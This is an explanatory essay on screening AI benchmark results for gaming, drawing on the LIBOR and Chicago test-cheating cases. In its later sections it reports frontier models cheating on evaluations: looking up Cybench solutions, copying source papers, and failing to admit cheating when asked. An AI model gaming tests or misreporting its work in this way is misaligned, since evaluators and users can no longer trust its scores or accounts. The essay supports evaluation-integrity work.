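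Researchers tested 56 open-weight models on MMLU and GSM8K. For the same amount of training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than older ones. They then gave every model the same extra training, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 math examples for GSM8K. Afterwards, the gap was about half a point on each test and no longer significant.

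Two further experiments make memorised answers an unlikely explanation. When the researchers gave only the older models some of this training, they reproduced an advantage of similar size, 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. They also changed the format of two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag. Newer models had almost no advantage when the test measured which answer they rated as the most likely continuation of the question, but they led by 12.0 and 11.4 points when the same questions appeared as multiple choice. Their lead therefore apparently came from being better at multiple choice, not from greater knowledge.

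These effects are much larger than anything in Epoch's test, but the two studies do not contradict each other. Epoch's cut-off excluded both MMLU and GSM8K. It also compared reported with unreported benchmarks, and practice at a format helps with both. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues could see the effect because they knew each model's training compute and could train the models further. Outsiders can rarely do either with the leading closed models.

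It is debatable how much of the 7 and 19 points to call inflation. Practising mathematics problems may make a model more useful for solving them, but skill at answering multiple-choice questions has little use outside exams. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compare this preparation to altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which the organisers allowed all athletes to do. They assume nobody can reliably detect or forbid preparation for the test, and propose giving all models the same preparation before testing them.

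This kind of training confounds a screen because it is an innocent, or at least permitted, cause of the pattern that gaming would produce. Conversely, some forms of gaming look like ordinary preparation. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) describes an audit that compares a model's results on original and reworded questions, and warns that a developer could pass it by training on reworded questions. It adds that nobody should quote a clean result as proof that a model is uncontaminated, or a positive one as proof that a named developer trained on the benchmark.

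### When banks reported their own interest rates

Banks once published numbers about themselves that had many of the same problems. The London Interbank Offered Rate, or LIBOR, was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. *Essays on Libor Manipulation* (Youle, 2014) describes how 16 banks each submitted an estimate every working day of what it would cost them to borrow dollars. The calculation dropped the four highest and four lowest quotes and averaged the other eight. More than $300 trillion of financial contracts referred to the rate, so a bank could profit from moving it by one basis point (0.01 percentage points).

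The first public screen, published by The Wall Street Journal in May 2008, compared banks' Libor quotes with an outside measure, the price of insurance against their default, which should rise when lending to them becomes riskier. By that measure, several banks' quotes were too low. *Libor manipulation?* (Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues, 2012) reports that the newspaper admitted its analysis "doesn't prove that banks are lying or manipulating Libor". The paper then applied its own screen for collusion and, according to Youle, found suspicious patterns.

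Other comparisons suggested the same thing. Before August 2007, banks' quotes were 6 to 12 basis points above the Eurodollar bid rate, a market rate for dollar deposits held outside the United States. LIBOR then fell below that rate and mostly stayed 10 to 40 basis points below it until 2011. *The manipulation of LIBOR and related interest rates* also found large deviations from mid-2007, and inconsistent submissions from Barclays and HSBC. But the financial crisis had disrupted the comparison markets too, so the deviations could not prove manipulation.

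These screens were also too coarse to detect small lies. Youle used a finer one, based on the rule for calculating the rate. A bank that wants to lower LIBOR gains nothing by quoting below the fourth-lowest of the other banks' quotes, because the calculation then drops its quote. Manipulated quotes should therefore cluster at that level, with unusually few just below it. In the data for 2005 to early 2011, 7.1% of quotes were within one basis point below it, compared with 10.5% in a model of honest quotes.

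Youle had no clean period to study, so had to estimate honest behaviour from the same quotes that banks might have manipulated. Youle therefore looked for a sharp break at the fourth-lowest quote, a break that ordinary similarities between banks' costs should not produce. This worked partly because the rule was precise and the banks supplied about 16,800 quotes over 1,050 trading days. AI labs publish only a few major models a year, and no shared formula makes a particular score the most profitable to report.

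Even this screen could not reliably identify the manipulators. In Youle's simulations with the weakest incentives to cheat, it flagged a manipulating bank in 42% of 500-day samples and an honest one in 23%. The honest bank risked being flagged because manipulators moved their quotes close to its own. The timing of suspicious quotes was loosely correlated across banks, which could have come from either an agreement or similar trading positions.

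Internal messages and admissions confirmed that Barclays had manipulated its LIBOR submissions. In 2012 the bank agreed to pay more than $400 million to American and British authorities, whose published evidence showed that traders had asked for favourable submissions since at least 2005, two years before LIBOR diverged from comparable rates. In 2006 one employee wrote, "I am going 90 although 91 is what I should be posting." That understated the rate by one basis point, too little to detect by comparing submissions with market prices. British regulators found that the bank's submissions were consistent with about 70% of the roughly 100 trader requests they analysed.

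In another case, the more accurate quote looked suspicious. In September 2007, Barclays's quotes were 6 to 9 basis points above the next highest in three categories of dollar loans, and the press took this as a sign of trouble at the bank. Its managers believed that other banks were reporting unrealistically low rates, and told staff to submit rates closer to theirs. That November, staff who thought 5.50% was the right figure submitted 5.30%. A screen that compared each bank only with the rest of the panel would have flagged Barclays for the higher figure and cleared it for the lower one.

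The statistics had left open whether banks coordinated the manipulation. The messages also showed that some of it was coordinated, since they implicated at least four other banks in cooperating with requests from Barclays's traders. Youle's data gave no sign of a single stable cartel and were more consistent with banks usually acting alone and occasionally helping one another.

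## Checking a flagged result

A flag on a benchmark report may well be a false alarm. The person who raised it usually has only the score and the lab's description of the test, whereas LIBOR investigators could read the banks' messages.

### Why most flags may be wrong

In an invented set of 100 benchmark reports, labs have gamed five. A screen catches 55% of gamed reports and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. On average, it flags 2.75 of the five gamed reports and 4.75 of the 95 honest ones. The share of its flags that are right is therefore

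2.75 / (2.75 + 4.75) ≈ 37%.

The screen seldom flags an honest report, but honest reports outnumber gamed ones by 19 to one in this example, so many flags are still wrong. If labs had gamed one report in 100, about 10% of the flags would be right, compared with about 73% if they had gamed 20 in 100. Nobody knows the real proportion for AI benchmarks, so nobody can say how likely a single flag is to be right.

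A second check makes flags much more reliable. If it confirms 80% of the gamed reports among the flags and 10% of the honest ones, 2.2 gamed reports and about 0.5 honest ones remain, so 82% of the confirmed flags are right. This assumes that the two checks' errors are unrelated. If an unusual harness caused the first false alarm, a second check that is also sensitive to the harness could easily repeat it.

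### Retesting classrooms in Chicago

Schools are a good example of a screen followed by a proper check. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously on standardised tests in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago's elementary classrooms each year, close to the rate in the invented example. Their screen looked for classes with unusually large gains and suspicious answers, such as many pupils giving the same block of answers, or getting easy questions wrong and hard ones right.

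In 2002 Arne Duncan, the head of Chicago's public schools, invited Jacob and Levitt to choose classes for retesting. Specially trained staff gave pupils a different version of the exam three to four weeks after the first and closely guarded the answer sheets (Jacob and Levitt 2002, *Catching Cheating Teachers*).

According to Chicago Booth's *The Cheating Curve*, the district retested 117 classrooms, 76 of them under suspicion. Of the suspected classrooms, 51 had suspicious answers and large gains, 21 had only suspicious answers, and four had drawn anonymous allegations. The other 41 classrooms were controls. Some had large gains but ordinary answers, and Jacob and Levitt chose the rest at random.

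The classes the screen flagged lost their gains on the retest, while the randomly chosen classes kept nearly all of theirs. The high-gain classes with ordinary answers did even better in reading and slightly worse in mathematics.

Each control group tested a different innocent explanation. If pupils had simply tried less hard the second time, scores in the random classes should have fallen too. If large gains were mostly luck, they should also have faded in the high-gain classes with ordinary answers.

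Even then, the district looked for other evidence before punishing anyone. It investigated 29 classrooms where scores had fallen by more than one grade level on average, examined erasure marks on the answer sheets and visited the schools. It then disciplined a substantial number of teachers and dismissed some of them. Jacob and Levitt knew of only one earlier case in a decade where a teacher had been disciplined, although the district had been retesting about 100 classrooms a year.

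An AI version would retest flagged models alongside unflagged models with equally high scores and a few models chosen at random. That would be expensive, so it makes sense to start with cheaper checks, even though they are weaker.

### Scores that cannot occur

The easiest check requires only the score and the number of tasks. If every task counts equally, a single run on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified can score 75.0% or 75.2%, but not 75.1%. Psychologists use a similar check, called the GRIM test, on averages in published papers.

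A score that is impossible on the full benchmark often has an ordinary explanation. For example, a model that solves 358 of 477 tasks scores 75.1%, and OpenAI used a 477-task subset for some time. The check could therefore reveal that a lab left out some tasks without saying so.

Averaging over several runs weakens the check. In Poolside's *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the company's smaller coding model scores 69.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 46.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. Neither score is possible from a single run on all 500 tasks of the first test or all 731 public tasks of the second. But Poolside explains that it averaged four runs of each test. This reduces the gaps between possible scores to 0.05 and about 0.03 percentage points, so every score with one decimal place becomes possible.

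Publishing the number of tasks and the score of each run would make the check possible again. But the check mainly catches mistakes and undisclosed subsets of tasks, because anyone inventing a score can easily pick one that is possible for that number of tasks.

### Altered and fresh questions

A model that has memorised a test should do worse when the questions change. CleanScore, which Opoku and Banahene published in September 2026, pairs each public question with two rewrites that keep the same facts, numbers and answer. For each question, the advantage of the public wording is

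D = (1 if the model gets the original right, otherwise 0) − (share of the rewrites it gets right).

A model that solves the original and one of the two rewrites has D = 0.5. The audit averages D over 200 questions.

Rewriting can accidentally make a question harder, so Opoku and Banahene also wrote control questions that had never been public, each with two rewrites. No model could have memorised these, so any gap between the first wording and the rewrites comes from the rewriting alone. CleanScore reports an advantage only if the gap on the public questions is clearly above zero, and remains so after allowing for the control gap and another two points of possible mismatch.

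Opoku and Banahene tested five open-weight models on GSM8K and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Under this rule, none showed an advantage on either test. But in simulations with a ten-point advantage built in, the rule detected it only 5% of the time on GSM8K and 11% on ARC-Challenge. This is mainly because the audit had only 60 control questions for GSM8K and 40 for ARC-Challenge, too few to measure the control gap precisely. With 800 public questions and 200 controls, the detection rate on GSM8K would rise to 58%. They had registered a larger audit but had not yet run it.

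Memorising questions also helps models answer rewrites of them, a problem that more controls would not solve. Opoku and Banahene deliberately trained four small models on 100 of the GSM8K questions. Compared with questions left out of the training, accuracy rose by 25 points on the original wording and by 19 points on rewrites the models had never seen. CleanScore measures only the six-point difference, so it misses about 76% of the effect, with a 95% interval from 50% to 113%. One of the models, StableLM, gained 18 points on the original wording and 21 on the rewrites, so the audit's result would have had the wrong sign.

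The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters, and their training concentrated on a few questions, so the share could differ for leading models. But a clean result on reworded questions doesn't rule out gaming.

New questions are a better check on memorisation. According to Opoku and Banahene, some model families scored up to 8% lower on GSM1k, a set of new problems written to match GSM8K, while others scored hardly any lower. New problems may also be harder than the old ones, so other models need to take the same test, as control classes did in Chicago, before a flagged model's lower score means much.

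### Running the test again

Testing a model on fresh questions can expose memorisation, but it doesn't show whether a lab reported its luckiest run or tested a version that customers cannot use. An independent re-run can show this if it reproduces the original conditions closely enough.

An outside check can itself produce a misleading score. In CleanScore, Opoku and Banahene at first measured 71.0% on GSM8K for Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, well below its published score. They had limited each answer to 320 tokens (short pieces of text), and the model reached that limit on about 30% of the questions and rewrites. When they raised the limit to 768 tokens and used a program that recognised the model's answer format, it scored 93.0%, close to the published figure. The 22-point gap came from their original setup, but it could have been mistaken for inflation by the developer.

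The scoring method can matter even more. On ARC-Challenge, the same model scored 59.0% when Opoku and Banahene measured which answer text it gave the highest probability, and 90.0% when they prompted it to write the letter of its answer.

Different computing resources are another innocent reason for mismatched scores. Poolside gave its models two processor cores and 8 GB of memory per task on three coding benchmarks, but 32 cores and 48 GB on Terminal-Bench 2.0, whose tasks are more demanding. Someone who repeated Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the smaller allocation might get a lower score.

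Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 solved nearly all of Cybench, a set of 40 hacking challenges in which a model must find a secret string of text. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026) ran the same model on the 23 medium-difficulty challenges, and it solved 20 (87%). They used their own harness and allowed one attempt of at most 30 minutes per challenge. They also estimate that two runs of the same model can differ by about four challenges through chance alone. The gap between the two results is therefore no evidence that Anthropic's figure was wrong.

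A sensible re-run would start with the lab's stated settings and change one thing at a time. If giving the model more memory closes the gap between the reported and re-run scores, for example, the memory setting is probably the cause.

Agreement between the two scores doesn't prove that either is sound, because a model can take the same shortcut in both runs. Kouremetis and colleagues found signs of cheating in five of Claude Opus 4.6's 20 passes. According to *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), cheating also significantly affected an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the nonprofit METR.

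### Reading the logs

A full log records every message and action in a run, so it can show how a model reached its answer. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an AI judge called HackDetect to read 2,385 logs from 15 benchmarks. For each log, the judge assesses whether the test left a shortcut open, whether the model used it and whether the shortcut earned credit. A model that opens a hidden file but doesn't use it doesn't count as a case. Software then checks that the evidence the judge cites appears in the log.

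The share of logs with a confirmed problem ranged from 0% to 67.0%, depending on the benchmark. The highest figure comes from Frontier Science, a set of research questions, where models often found the source paper and copied its solution. That figure covers only the 494 of 960 runs that passed. For five benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, the researchers had picked out suspicious logs beforehand, so those percentages don't apply to the benchmarks as a whole.

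Shao and colleagues checked the judge against 53 Frontier Science logs that people had labelled. The judge flagged 31 logs, and 29 of them contained copied solutions, a precision of 0.94. People had found 38 such cases, so the judge's recall, the share of real cases it caught, was 0.76.

The judge's precision was 0.94 partly because most of the 53 logs contained copying, so the figure can't be assumed to hold on a benchmark where cheating is rare. The judge wrongly flagged two of the 12 genuine solutions, or 17%. If only 5% of logs contained copying and the error rates stayed the same, about 19% of its flags would be correct. Twelve logs are too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, and the rate must be lower on some benchmarks, because HackDetect flagged none of the 820 logs in five of its test sets.

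### From 0.3% to 37.1% on one benchmark

Published cheating rates for Cybench differ by a factor of more than 100. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, reported the lowest rate, with models solving challenges by cheating in 0.3% of logs. Kouremetis and colleagues at the security company dreadnode published the highest. They also describe Meerkat, an April 2026 audit in which Adam Stein, Davis Brown and colleagues found cheating in 16 of 464 successful runs.

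| Audit | Cheated passes as a share of all passes | Cheated passes as a share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | – | 0.3% |
| Meerkat | 3.4% | – |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, no rule against cheating | 37.1% (78 of 210) | 15.4% (78 of 506) |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, severe warning | 5.9% (11 of 185) | 2.2% (11 of 506) |

The rates differ partly because CAISI divided by all runs, including failures, while the other two audits divided only by successful runs. Dividing by all runs lowers the 37.1% to 15.4%.

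The models and conditions also differed. CAISI reviewed old logs, mostly from older models, and found four successful cases, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Kouremetis and colleagues tested 22 newer models and gave them web-search tools. In the run that produced the 37.1% figure, no instruction barred the models from looking up solutions, so some of what the audit counts as cheating broke no stated rule. A severe warning reduced the share to 5.9%.

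The definitions are just as important. CAISI counted only solutions that a model reached by cheating. A person confirmed each case, and CAISI calls its 0.3% a lower bound. Kouremetis and colleagues counted any pass in which the model had, for instance, searched for the challenge by name, whether or not it found the answer.

Kouremetis and colleagues say cheating inflated GPT-5.4's score fivefold, because only two of its ten passes were clean. But with a mild instruction not to cheat, GPT-5.4 passed 11 challenges, nine of them cleanly, so it could apparently solve most of them honestly. Across all models, a severe warning against cheating reduced passes only from 210 to 185. The fivefold figure is therefore better evidence of how models behaved than of how much cheating raised their scores.

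Attempts to cheat are more common than successful cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports an attempt rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 in AISI's own cybersecurity tests, which have explicit rules. In the study by Kouremetis and colleagues, the same model tried to cheat on 56.5% of challenges without a warning and 8.7% with the severe warning. A cheating rate depends on the test conditions, so it needs to be reported with the same details as a benchmark score.

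Asking the model whether it cheated is no substitute for reading the logs. In AISI's tests, models didn't reliably admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Reading a small sample of logs isn't enough either, and CAISI warns that spot checks can miss rare behaviour. If 0.3% of logs contain cheating, reading 100 at random gives a 26% chance of finding a case, and a 95% chance requires reading about 1,000.

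Some labs now audit their own benchmark results. Poolside found that all four of its agentic coding benchmarks were vulnerable to shortcuts, repaired the tests, and checked its own runs with an AI judge and human reviewers. It reported no significant cheating. A self-audit is better than no audit, but outsiders still have to trust Poolside's account of what the logs contained.

### Assessors inside the labs

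A lab could publish complete logs of its best run without disclosing its other runs. Finding those runs requires access to the lab's internal records. Two labs opened some of their records in late 2026.

In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. It compared them to examiners that regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

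OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Such access could help an assessor learn things that a re-run would not show, such as how many versions of a model the lab tested before choosing one to report. But this is only possible if launch scores are within the agreed scope. A delay could also be harmful, because a benchmark score attracts most attention in its first days. The comparison with bank examiners also overstates the assessors' authority, since bank examiners have legal powers, while these assessors depend on the lab's permission.

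METR works with both labs, which could help it notice if they adopt the same questionable practice.

### What would show an agreement

A failed retest can show that a score was too high without showing that two parties agreed to raise it. The Chicago Reporter wrote that the data in Chicago suggested individual teachers, not principals, had organised the cheating. *Bad Apples or Bad Orchards?*, a study of large school cheating scandals, found that they tend to arise when school and district leaders encourage staff to cheat together. Both findings can be true, because everyday cheating and the largest scandals may work differently. Many flagged classes in one school could be a sign of an organiser or of the same pressure on every teacher.

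Suppose a lab's model does far better on a secret test than on fresh questions of the same kind, and access records show that the lab had the secret questions before its run. The lab therefore had an opportunity to cheat. If the test-maker never approved the access, this suggests a leak or misconduct by the lab alone. If the test-maker did approve it, it may have wanted help finding errors and believed the lab's promise not to train on the questions.

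Evidence of an agreement has to show what both sides understood. A contract that paid the test-maker more for a higher score would be strong evidence. So would messages in which the test-maker offered to remove tasks because the lab's model had failed them, and the lab accepted. Investigators would also want to check whether the test-maker then removed those tasks and treated other labs the same way. The LIBOR messages were useful because they recorded both the requests and the responses.

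Without such records, testimony from someone involved may be the only way to tell whether two parties had an agreement or acted separately. Chicago officials also took anonymous tips seriously, and none of the four classes those tips identified would have met the screen's cut-offs.

### What a fair process owes those flagged

If nearly two-thirds of flags could be wrong, as in the invented example, publishing a list of flagged labs would mostly harm honest ones. An investigator should first give each lab the data, calculation and threshold behind its flag, and enough time to find its logs and reply. Someone with no stake in a competing model should make the decision.

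A person should also read the evidence behind any automated flag. Kouremetis and colleagues took particular care over actions that looked like cheating but were legitimate steps in solving a hacking challenge. Their software could not reliably distinguish these steps from cheating based on the commands alone.

Correcting a score requires different evidence from blaming someone for it. Shao and colleagues describe a test that gave full marks to an empty submission. The score was wrong and needed correcting, although the model had not pursued any shortcut. AISI likewise uses "cheating" to describe a model's actions without necessarily implying an intent to deceive. Terminal-Bench made the same distinction about OB-1's extra time.

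Labs that cooperate should not end up worse off than those that refuse, even if their logs contain embarrassing runs. If a lab refuses, the investigator can fairly mark its score as unverified, but a refusal isn't proof of gaming. If the checks clear a lab, the investigator should say so as publicly as they announced the flag.
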